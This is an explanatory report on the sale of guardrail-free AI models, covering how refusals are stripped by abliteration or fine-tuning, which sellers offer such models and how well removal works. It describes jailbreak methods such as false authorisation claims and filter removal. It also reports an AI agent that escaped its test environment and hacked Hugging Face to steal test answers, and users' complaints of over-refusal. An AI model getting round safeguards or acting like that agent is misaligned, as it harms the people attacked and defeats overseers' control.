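# The Private Sale of Guardrail-Free AI Models to Vetted Businesses and Governments

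## What is a guardrail-free model, and what is private restricted distribution?

A guardrail-free model is an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, that someone has modified to refuse few or no requests. For example, it will probably answer a user who asks how to make explosives from household items, while an ordinary commercial chatbot will probably decline. Sellers mostly call such models "uncensored" or "unrestricted".

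Anyone can download thousands of guardrail-free models without paying, but some sellers charge for them. Some of these sellers say they supply only approved or professional customers, including businesses and government bodies. Private restricted distribution is the supply of a guardrail-free model to selected customers, outside any scheme that the model's original developer runs. It depends on vetting, which means checking who the customer is, what the product is for and whether anyone has authorised that use. It is hard to know how much vetting takes place. Few cases of properly vetted private sale are on the public record and most contracts are secret, so much of what people believe about the trade comes from sellers' own web pages or from comparison with older markets in hacking tools and spyware.

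The location of the guardrails determines what a seller can promise about such a model and what it can enforce after the sale. That location depends on who has the model's weights.

### Weights, and who holds them

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then determine how the model turns a user's text into a reply. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to the knobs and dials in a machine. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and also change the weights.

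The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a scale of how much access developers give outsiders to their models. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Other models are available through an app or an API, an interface that lets a customer's own software send requests. Some developers also let customers train a model further on the developer's servers. In all of these cases the developer keeps the weights and the model is "closed", as Claude, Gemini and most of OpenAI's GPT models are. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. People often call these models "open source", though most of their developers hold back the training data and training code.

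A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the old version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but users would still have their copies.

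To remove a model's refusals permanently, a private seller needs its weights, which the developers of closed models do not share. The seller could train a model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, or obtain stolen weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It is therefore fairly safe to infer that sellers probably modify open-weight models, which anyone can download. This would roughly limit the quality of their products to that of the best open-weight models, which the same report estimated were somewhat less than a year behind the best closed ones.

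### The layers of guardrails

The guardrails on a closed commercial model are several components that run in different places, though people talk about them as if they were one.

Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so every copy of the model has them. After the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text, the developer trains it further on examples and human ratings so that it declines certain requests. Developers can make these refusals fairly fine-grained. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a refusal boundary that the company can tighten for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

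A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally decline. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Developers of closed models therefore add filters, usually smaller AI models called classifiers, that screen what users send in and what the main model sends back. In a description of the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", meaning work that serves both attackers and defenders. They let through much of the "low-risk dual use" group and are meant to leave benign work, such as fixing known bugs, alone. Anthropic set the threshold so that a request has to look clearly safe to pass, and it accepts that this blocks some harmless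 requests.

The high-risk group includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) and writing exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. Security professionals routinely do both. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing it and under what authority, and a classifier that sees only a prompt can seldom establish either. Anthropic expected to block the whole group on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew were acting properly. Every scheme for selling or granting looser access, whether run by developers or others, is in some sense a response to that problem.

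Account monitoring is the remaining layer. A company that runs a model on its own servers knows which account sent which request. It can keep records, look for patterns that no single prompt would reveal, and suspend the customer. Anthropic monitors accounts with automated systems and human review, and it prepared a way to switch one tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

When someone other than the developer runs the weights, the safeguards that sat outside them are gone. The filters were programs on the developer's servers, and the new operator need not run any. OpenAI has published a safety classifier that anyone can run alongside an open model, but using it is optional, and as Casper and colleagues point out, a user who controls the model can trivially disable such filters. The developer cannot monitor use at all, because it has no account to watch. In the model card for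 gpt-oss, OpenAI acknowledged that businesses may have to build extra safeguards to match those in its hosted products, and that if attackers train the refusals away, OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in stronger terms, stating that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once a developer has released the weights. The claim has some credibility because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the document, publishes the open-weight GLM models and has an obvious interest in open release. The other is Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. An open-weight model therefore reaches its users with a single layer of guardrails, and removing that layer produces a guardrail-free model.

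A seller can restore the outer layers, though, if it keeps the guardrail-free model on its own servers and sells hosted access, meaning customers use the model without getting a copy of the weights. The seller can then filter requests, keep logs and close accounts just as a developer can, but whether it does so is a business decision.

### What removal changes, and what it leaves alone

Most guardrail-free models are made by fine-tuning or abliteration. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, and if those examples show compliance with requests the model used to refuse, its tendency to refuse weakens. Abliteration edits the weights directly to suppress the internal pattern that produces refusals. Both methods work because refusal training leaves most of the model unchanged. A model learns most of what it knows in the first stage of training, from trillions of fragments of text,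 and the later stages mainly affect which parts of that knowledge it will use. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, and that those capabilities return quickly under further training. Removing refusals changes this wrapper, so it does not teach a model to write a working exploit if the model could not write one before.

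That claim covers only the removal of refusals. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills, given enough specialist material. A seller might do both to the same model, and a customer who saw only the finished product would have trouble telling how much of its performance came from each. A user can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt, without any training. O'Brien and colleagues built models that lacked knowledge of biological threats by filtering the relevant texts out of the training data, and found that the models could still answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a source containing the answer.

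The filtering held up well, and it is the main exception to the rule that whoever has the weights can undo a developer's precautions because, as Tse and colleagues explain, a later user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Developers may not be able to use this defence for hacking skills, though. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can separate dangerous abilities from closely related useful ones, and they give offensive and defensive cybersecurity as their example. This helps a vendor of security models, because the open-weight model probably already contains the knowledge its customers want.

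The refusals that remain are unlikely to be permanent. Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive tampering, and some have reported resistance to thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attacked these defences, the best lasted several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which is a small amount of training.

### Four channels

People who want a model with few or no refusals can get one through four channels, which differ in who can control the model once it is in use.

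| Channel | Who holds the weights | Who checks the customer | Who sees the use | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free download | Everyone who downloads them | Nobody | Only the user | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
| Open subscription | The seller | Nobody, beyond taking payment | The seller, if it chooses to look | The seller |
| Private restricted distribution, hosted | The seller | The seller | The seller, within whatever privacy terms it has agreed | The seller |
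| Private restricted distribution, weights delivered | The customer, and the seller | The seller, before delivery | Only the customer | Nobody in practice; the seller can only enforce a contract |
| Developer access programme | The developer, sometimes through a cloud company | The developer, sometimes with a government | The developer, with exemptions for some customers | The developer |

Private restricted distribution has two rows because hosting a model is so different from delivering it. When the seller delivers the weights, it vets the customer once, and everything after that depends on the customer keeping its word and keeping the file secure. With hosted access, the seller keeps at least technical control over the customer's use.

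Free download is the least controlled channel. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stripped of their guardrails stayed up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined user can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Free download is also the baseline for judging the other channels. The marginal risk of a private sale is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with the many models that are free to download.

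With an open subscription, customers pay to use the same sort of model on someone else's machines. Alby, for instance, advertises uncensored open models that customers pay for by the request, without creating an account. According to its page, the only limit is the law, as set out in the terms of service. Such services are practical because the largest open-weight models need hardware that few people own.

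Developer access programmes most resemble private restricted distribution from the customer's side, since both involve an application and an approval, but the product is different. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, gives approved security professionals models with fewer blocking classifiers, but Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full and the company may narrow or withdraw the access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the highest of the programme's three tiers. OpenAI's counterpart has covered a model that, in the company's words as reported by TechRound, "lowers the refusal boundary for legitimate cybersecurity work". OpenAI also states that its current version, Daybreak, does not remove all safeguards or all refusals, and that approved users may not extend it to outside customers. An approved customer of either company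 is therefore still using a model with guardrails, which the developer has adjusted for that customer and can restore.

Monitoring is the least settled part of the developers' programmes. Many businesses want zero retention, a promise that the provider will not store their prompts and outputs, but this conflicts with the need to watch for misuse. Anthropic's programme requires data retention by default but exempts some organisations. OpenAI began previewing a compromise in August 2026. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes it as a way to monitor for risky activity while still discarding the customer's data. A private seller that promises zero retention faces the same conflict without a developer's resources for working around it. Without records, it would struggle to investigate a complaint about a customer it had approved.

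Private restricted distribution is the only one of the four channels in which a seller claims to choose the customers and the model's developer is not involved. The developer does not approve the sale, cannot end it, and may never learn of it. The seller decides how to check customers, if it checks them at all.

In practice, the categories overlap, especially private distribution and open subscription. A service may market itself to professionals yet admit almost anyone. Abliteration.ai's *Zero Retention* page (2026) makes the kind of data-handling promise that corporate buyers look for, but the company has also advertised a $10-a-month plan in *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*. A seller could vet customers at that price, but would have little money for careful checks.

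A model can also move between channels. In 2026, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and only later published the full weights. Tse and colleagues offer this as an example of responsible staging, and it may well be one. Publishing the weights also let anyone download the model for free, strip out its refusals, and sell the result to vetted customers or anyone else.

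The useful evidence about a service that calls itself restricted is whether it rejects applicants, and on what grounds. Sales pages seldom include this information, so a service known only from its seller's description could belong in either the second or third row of the table.

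## Who sells these models, and on what terms?

The best-documented seller is Abliteration.ai, a startup founded in 2025 and based in Palo Alto, California. It markets its models to security teams, defence contractors and government agencies, but almost anyone can open an account. Most other sellers with public price lists are just as open. The clearest case of someone approving each customer by hand is an individual who doesn't appear to charge anything.

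### Abliteration.ai's models and prices

On 31 August 2026, Abliteration.ai launched abliterated-model-large-v2, an abliterated version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company says the edit did not change the model's skill at reasoning, coding or working as an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser). The company advertised the model for offensive hacking, testing agents and red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

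The company sells only hosted access and charges by the amount of input and output text. famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify the company's statement that it did the editing itself, and that other people had already published abliterated versions of GLM-5.3. It concludes that the business depends mainly on hosting, which seems right, since few customers own the hardware such a large model needs.

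A cheaper model followed on 23 October. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, reported that it is a modified copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, another Chinese open-weight model. It accepts images as well as text and can take in about a million tokens (fragments of text, such as short words) at once. The "1017" probably stands for 17 October, which would mean the company was selling its version within a week of the original's release. The company described the product as meant for "product owners and defenders". Wright doubted that defenders would be the only people interested, and cited a TechCrunch test from September in which the company's AI granted requests for code to steal passwords saved in the Chrome browser and for help with growing a dangerous pathogen.

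LiteLLM's *Abliteration*, a guide for developers who reach the service through LiteLLM's software, gives the prices as of 26 October 2026:

| Model | Price per million tokens sent | Price per million tokens in replies |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 version | $3 | $5 |
| DeepSeek version | $1 | $2 |
| Older basic model | $1 | $3 |

A thousand-token question with a thousand-token answer therefore costs less than one cent, even on the most expensive model. Prices have fallen since March 2026, when the company's page listed the basic model, *abliterated-model*, at about $5 per million tokens for both input and output.

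Customers can also subscribe. As of May 2026, the company's *Pricing* page listed about 6.7 million tokens for $20 a month for individuals and about 16.7 million for $50 a month for teams. It also listed a free trial of roughly 500 tokens that required no payment card.

### What the company controls, and what it leaves to customers

Organisations can add the Policy Gateway, a product that sits between their software and the model. They write their own rules as code, and the gateway applies them to each request and logs the decision with a short reason code. They can test a new rule in simulation, or on a small share of their traffic, before applying it everywhere.

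On the May price list, the gateway came in tiers of $600, $2,000 and $6,000 a month. Each tier included a token allowance that worked out at $3 per million, the same rate as the $20 plan. An organisation that wanted the controls had to commit to at least thirty times the volume of that plan.

In *Uncensored LLM API with developer-owned controls* (2026), Abliteration.ai tells customers that legal, safety and policy controls belong to their own application, and its gateway reflects that view. This arrangement is reasonable for a bank that wants to limit what its staff and chatbots can do with a permissive model. But it does not stop a customer who means harm, because that customer will either not buy the gateway or write rules that allow everything.

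Under its zero-retention promise, the company processes prompts, replies and images in memory and by default doesn't write them to disk, according to *Data Handling at abliteration.ai* (2026). It does keep token counts, request times, error codes and billing records, typically for as long as the account exists. It also says it doesn't train models on customers' text or share that text with anyone else.

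The gateway doesn't store the text of requests, so its audit log can show that a request passed under a particular rule, but not what the user asked for. A customer that wants to investigate its own staff has to keep its own copies. The company does, however, advertise custom retention periods for its largest customers. Customers can't easily check any of these promises from outside.

A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models cannot generate images or video and won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. The service is therefore not quite "guardrail-free." Since the company can block these two kinds of text, its decision not to block malware is a commercial choice.

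### The customers it says it wants

Most of Abliteration.ai's marketing describes professional work. For security testers, *Build the cyber tooling other models refuse* lists tasks such as reproducing a known software flaw to test a patch, analysing malware, writing rules to detect attacks, and preparing material for authorised mock attacks. A mainstream model would probably do several of these, including writing the detection rules. Preparing material for mock attacks is closer to what Anthropic calls high-risk dual use, which it expected to block on Claude Fable 5. In the company's example, the model complies after the user cites the reference number of an authorised test, but any user could type such a number.

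The company also tries to sell to trust-and-safety teams, who moderate content on online platforms. These teams need large numbers of abusive messages, labelled by type and severity, to train the software that filters such messages out, so a model that refuses to write abuse is of little use to them.

*AI for defense and government contractors with mission-critical workflows* (2026) is mostly about stability. A contractor that builds a product on a mainstream model risks the provider changing its rules and breaking the product, perhaps in the middle of a government contract. Abliteration.ai offers to let the contractor set the rules. The intended work sounds ordinary: analysis, drafting, sorting incoming material, and running agents under supervision. The sample request is for a checklist for introducing an AI system.

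Abliteration.ai goes further in its pitch to government agencies. *Customer-Controlled AI Access for Authorized Government Missions* says the company won't substitute a private vendor's content policy for an agency's legal authority, and illustrates this with two mocked-up chats. In one, another provider's model declines to write code for controlling an autonomous military vehicle and offers to help with non-operational simulations instead. In the other, Abliteration.ai's model agrees to the same request but writes code for a simulated vehicle on a training route, so the two products differ less in this example than the company presumably intended.

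Abliteration.ai also tells agencies that it has registered in SAM.gov, the US government's database of suppliers. Firms generally have to register there before they can win federal contracts, so this is evidence that the company wants government business, but it doesn't show that any agency has bought anything.

The standard government offer is also narrow. It covers pilots (small trials) that use neither classified material nor "controlled unclassified information", a US category for material that is sensitive but not secret. *Defense AI policy training data for authorized pilots* (2026) adds that stricter handling would require a separate contract and computing environment. Such a contract would probably be the closest the company comes to private restricted distribution. In its government pitches, the company doesn't name an agency that has signed one.

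Abliteration.ai says one of the first areas of strong demand is testing AI agents like those that banks and other large companies deploy, famesystems reports. The tester tries to trick an agent into doing something it isn't authorized to do, and a model that rarely refuses will write the tricks. This is the company's own account of its sales, but it is plausible because the work is legal and well funded, and a mainstream model may decline to do it.

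Abliteration.ai does not require standard identity verification, and customers do not have to prove that they belong to its target market, so a person with no employer can buy the same model as a defence contractor.

### Venice.ai and the competition from free models

Venice.ai is a broader marketplace that sells both guardrail-free and mainstream models. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 144 models on the service, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Venice.ai also commissioned its own model from the creator of Dolphin, a popular line of uncensored models. The creator fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and edited its weights directly.

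Venice.ai reports that its model refuses 2.2% of requests, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing which requests the testers used. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Venice.ai's model may well be more compliant than average, or its test may have been easier.

Venice.ai's prices are low, at $0.20 per million tokens sent to a model called Venice Uncensored 1.1 and $0.50 for a role-play model. Abliteration.ai charges fifteen times the first price for text sent to its version of GLM-5.3, though GLM-5.3 is probably a much stronger model. Venice.ai also isn't selling exclusive access, since the weights of the model it commissioned are public and volunteers have repackaged them dozens of times.

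Free models probably explain much of this pricing. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs identified 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face from at least 1,055 producers, most of whom had published just one. After a tool that automates the removal of refusals came out in late 2025, output rose from about 89 new models a month to about 338. These counts are approximate because an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. Even so, a seller can hardly charge much for removing refusals when hundreds of people do it for free, though it can charge for running a large model and making it easy to use.

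Other companies now compete on that. AllModels advertises its *Abliterated Model Router* as a single connection to "every abliterated model". The router sends each request to one of several providers and switches to another if the first fails. Its list includes abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the two models behind Abliteration.ai's recent products, and sign-up is free. When Abliteration.ai launched its GLM-5.3 version, the investor and podcast host Ejaaz Amahadeen told readers to expect a "grey market" of companies selling jailbroken versions of the same model, according to Gizmodo. Something like that market now exists, though its sellers operate openly.

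Customers can also use Abliteration.ai's model without dealing with Abliteration.ai. Routeway's *Abliterated Model Large V2* lists the GLM-5.3 version on a third-party marketplace at $5.25 per million tokens for both input and output. That is 75% above the direct price for input and 5% above it for output. Buyers there are Routeway's customers, so any check on them would depend at least partly on Routeway.

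Consumer services ask for even less. Unbottled.ai's *Uncensored AI Chat* offers 128 models, 15 of them uncensored or abliterated, and lets a visitor start chatting in a browser on free credits without signing up. It also pays people 10% of what the customers they refer spend, so it has an obvious reason not to turn many customers away.

### Weights released by individual approval

A few people who remove a model's refusals try to choose who gets the modified model. Hugging Face lets a model's owner add a request form, so users can see the model's page but can't download the files until the owner approves.

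One person on Hugging Face has used this feature for an altered version of a large open-weight model. Applicants must share their contact information, and the owner reviews each request by hand. The owner calls the model "dangerous" and says non-researchers are excluded.

As written, this is stricter than anything Abliteration.ai publicly requires. It resembles private restricted distribution with the weights delivered, except that the owner lists no price. But the owner doesn't explain who counts as a researcher or how an applicant could prove it. One person working alone can look up a name or an email address but probably can't establish much more.

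The restriction may also achieve little, since a rejected applicant can download a similar model elsewhere. The owner may just want to avoid personally supplying a criminal. That is a decent reason to have an application form, but it is a different aim from keeping such models away from criminals altogether.

### Security firms and suppliers to governments

Kindo, a company that makes AI tools for security and IT teams, has the clearest public offer to governments apart from Abliteration.ai's. Its WhiteRabbitNeo models are variants of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models with extra training in cybersecurity. *Update to Open Source WhiteRabbitNeo Project Brings Smarter AI to DevSecOps* reports that version 2.5 was trained on 1.7 million samples of offensive and defensive material, up from 100,000 for the previous version. Buyers therefore get a model with more cybersecurity knowledge as well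 as fewer refusals.

Kindo's 2025 press release, *Kindo Launches WhiteRabbitNeo Version 3*, called the model "open-weight, uncensored" and suited to sensitive work for enterprises and governments. The main attraction is that customers can run it on an air-gapped network, one with no internet connection, which gives them complete privacy, even from Kindo. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and Kindo's *Introducing WhiteRabbitNeo V3* contrasts this with sharing a heavily censored model in the cloud.

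The model's small size limited what it could do. Version 3 solved by itself 5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Kindo presented this as matching much larger systems, but an agency with serious offensive aims would have wanted a more capable model.

WhiteRabbitNeo is not a restricted product. SecurityWeek reported that version 2.5 was available on Hugging Face, and Kindo's announcement of version 3 refers to an "open version". That wording suggests Kindo may keep another version for paying customers. If so, that version could be a real case of private distribution, but the announcement does not describe its terms.

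Little is documented about contract sales to governments. Abliteration.ai and Kindo both advertise to them, but this shows only that the sellers want such customers. Defence contractors that build hacking tools could also modify an open-weight model themselves and supply it as part of a larger system. At least one has probably done so, since removing refusals is cheap and the customers have the legal authority to do things that a mainstream model would decline to help with. This is an inference from incentives. Such a contract could easily stay secret, and it might not list the modified model as a separate item.

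### Sellers who advertise to criminals

Some sellers leave out the professional language. Kriminal.ai markets a chatbot directly to cybercriminals and promises "no filters, no guardrails". Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that Google indexes the site, that it has a public price list with five tiers, and that customers pay in cryptocurrency. Researchers found that Kriminal.ai was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's Grok model, so it may not have a modified model of its own.

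Luciferus is closer to the services above, because it appears to run a model that the seller controls. Researchers at the security firm Sophos found it advertised on the hacking forum Exploit on 24 August 2026. Markovic (2026) explains in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the seller's control keeps Luciferus usable for longer than a jailbreak, which stops working once the developer of the mainstream model fixes the weakness it exploits.

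The seller claims that Luciferus runs on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights). The researchers could not verify this and suspected, with low confidence, that the model is really a version of Qwen, the family of free Chinese models that WhiteRabbitNeo also started from. They noted that many services like Luciferus probably rely on modified open models.

The researchers also tested the cheapest tier by asking for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. Luciferus replied with source code and an explanation in Russian. The researchers didn't run the code, so the test doesn't show whether it works.

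The forum advertisement offers three subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's website lists three with different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. The forum post also describes a custom tier that the website leaves out. Markovic reports that buyers of this tier get a private model, training on their own data and dedicated computing power, at a price that depends on their needs.

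A legitimate company might buy the same package from a legitimate supplier. A seller can offer a private model at a negotiated price to a bank or to a ransomware gang, so neither privacy nor a high price is evidence that the seller has vetted the buyer.

### How much of the visible market is restricted?

The table compares the sellers and distributors by what they offer and how a customer gets it.

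| Seller or distributor | Product | Stated customers | Price | How a customer gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration.ai | Hosted versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Security testers, trust-and-safety teams, defence contractors, agencies | $1 to $3 per million tokens sent, $2 to $5 for replies; $600 to $6,000 a month with the Policy Gateway | Opens an account |
| Venice.ai | Hosted models, including a commissioned version of Mistral-Small-24B | Developers | From $0.20 per million tokens sent | Uses the service, or downloads the commissioned model |
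| AllModels | Connection to several hosts of abliterated models | Developers | Varies by host | Signs up for free |
| Unbottled.ai | Chat service with 15 uncensored models | General public | Free credits, then paid | Opens the website |
| Kindo | WhiteRabbitNeo, which customers run themselves | Enterprises and governments | Open version free | Downloads the open version |
| Individual on Hugging Face | Altered weights | Researchers | None listed | Applies, and the owner decides |
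| Luciferus | Hosted model, probably a modified open one | Users of a hacking forum | $22 to $75 a month; private model by negotiation | Subscribes |
| Kriminal.ai | Jailbroken access to Grok | Cybercriminals | Five tiers, in cryptocurrency | Pays on the website |

Only the individual on Hugging Face publicly requires approval to get the model, and that person doesn't appear to be selling anything. The paid services advertise to quite different people, but their public offers should be classed with free downloads and open subscriptions. On this evidence, hardly any of the visible paid market is restricted.

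Sales that aren't publicly advertised could be more restricted. Abliteration.ai offers custom volumes and dedicated capacity to customers who get in touch, and a seller that negotiates each contract can at least ask who the customer is. A supplier that worked only through such contracts would have little reason to publish prices or let strangers sign up. The visible market would therefore look open even if a sizeable restricted trade existed alongside it, and public price lists don't show how large that trade is.

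## Why do companies want a model that rarely refuses, and does it deliver?

Much legitimate security work looks like crime when a model has only the text to go on. An analyst investigating a break-in, for example, has to give the model the attacker's commands. Testers of AI agents and trust-and-safety teams, two of the groups that Abliteration.ai tries to attract, want a model that will write attacks or abuse on request. Armed forces have also asked for models that refuse less, for different reasons. Other buyers care less about refusals than about where the model runs, because they hold client records or passwords they can't send to another company.

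The number of such buyers is hard to estimate. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* (2026) counts more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers tag with words like "abliterated" or "uncensored", and 22 million downloads of them in 30 days. But a download may come from a bank, a hobbyist, a criminal or an automated script. One well-documented emergency gives better evidence of what a company needs.

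### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials, and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend.

Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI models to read the attack log, which contained more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models on their providers' servers. The requests included large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' guardrails blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. The model helped the team reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the work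 took hours instead of the usual days, and that using its own machines had the further benefit of keeping the attack data and credentials on its systems.

Hugging Face didn't name the models that failed. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) mentions only an unnamed American model.

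GLM-5.2 wasn't a guardrail-free model, though people who dislike guardrails like to cite this case. Z.AI had released it to everyone on 16 June, and Hugging Face names that original release, not an abliterated copy. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Its trained refusals were weak. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that some hackers got past them by claiming a defensive purpose.

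The refusals in GLM-5.2's weights apparently didn't get in the way of the investigation. Hugging Face benefited from avoiding a commercial provider's filters, which it could have done with any open-weight model. Abliterating GLM-5.2 first would probably have helped little. A hosted guardrail-free model, like those Abliteration.ai sells access to, might also have handled the logs, but Hugging Face would have had to send live credentials to a startup during a break-in. The case is good evidence for keeping a capable model on one's own machines, but much weaker evidence for removing its refusals.

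Hugging Face drew roughly this lesson. It advised defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it, but added that it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. The AI researcher Andrew Ng went further in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), calling the case a clear example of why open models make cyber defence easier. But Ng still wants models to refuse clearly criminal requests. An argument for publishing weights also doesn't depend on anyone removing the refusals afterwards.

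The attack also shows the risk of running an unrestricted agent. The week after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI confirmed that the attacking agent had been a combination of its own models. According to ThreatDown, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skill with reduced refusals and without its usual filters. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. A company that runs a guardrail-free agent on its own network takes a similar risk, probably with a weaker model but also with fewer specialists watching it.

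### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Other users share Hugging Face's frustration. According to the technology site KOCPC, many security researchers have complained that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models block even defensive and investigative questions. Wright reports that AI users more generally complain that the leading models often mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones.

Much of the friction on Fable 5 comes from filters outside the model. SecureWorld's *Alert* explains that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5, with guardrails that send high-risk security questions to a safer model. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, puts the rate of such rerouting below 5%. If that is an average over all users, the rate could be far higher for someone who analyses malware all day.

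The complaints are anecdotes, so they don't show how much time security teams lose, but they are believable because Anthropic knowingly set its filters to block some harmless work. Those filters run on Anthropic's servers, so a customer can avoid them by switching to any open-weight model, abliterated or not.

The case for removing trained refusals is stronger when they obstruct the work. They may do so when a company needs a model to write large numbers of abusive messages or attacks on the company's own chatbot. A refusal may also stop an agent working overnight, when nobody is there to rephrase the request.

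### Does removal get rid of the refusals?

Mostly, though the results vary a lot from one edited model to the next.

The best-known test comes from Anthropic. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks didn't succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that Anthropic tried three techniques 50 times each. A cover story about an authorised exercise worked in 64% of runs, a prompting technique that Anthropic's own service doesn't permit worked in 92%, and abliteration worked every time.

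The team also tested a broader range of clearly harmful requests. The original GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of them, and the abliterated version refused between 2% and 12%. The edit took about 2,200 hours of graphics processor time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200.

If a cover story falsely claiming authorisation got unmodified GLM-5.3 to comply about two times in three, a true claim should work about as often, since the model can't check either. A penetration tester with a signed contract might therefore get a good deal of help from the unmodified model just by describing the job.

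Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Independent research supports the general result but makes abliteration look less dependable. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) used several methods to make 42 edited versions of ten open-weight models. Young gave each version 972 harmful prompts and had a separate AI model judge which responses were refusals. The original models refused about 80% of the prompts on average, and the edited versions about 32%.

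The results vary widely around that average. The table shows them for the newer of the two large models Young tested from each family.

| Model | Refusals by the original | Refusals after the most effective edit | Refusals after the least effective edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 10.8% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0% | 28.5% |

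One of the Gemma edits failed and left the model refusing slightly more than before. Young gave every method the same limited search budget, so a persistent editor could do better, and some have. A version of Qwen3.8-27B already on Hugging Face refused only 1.4% of the prompts.

The results also depend partly on chance. When Young repeated the edits on two small models, changing little except the random starting point, the refusal rate typically shifted by about nine percentage points, and in one case by 25. Two sellers could apply the same method to the same model and get noticeably different products, so a buyer should test the exact version on offer.

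A low refusal rate also doesn't guarantee useful answers. Young ran the answers that weren't refusals through a second classifier, which rated only about three-quarters of those from the larger models as harmful. The rest may have been evasive, incomplete or wrong. Venice.ai's self-reported 2.2% refusal rate doesn't measure how often its model gives such answers.

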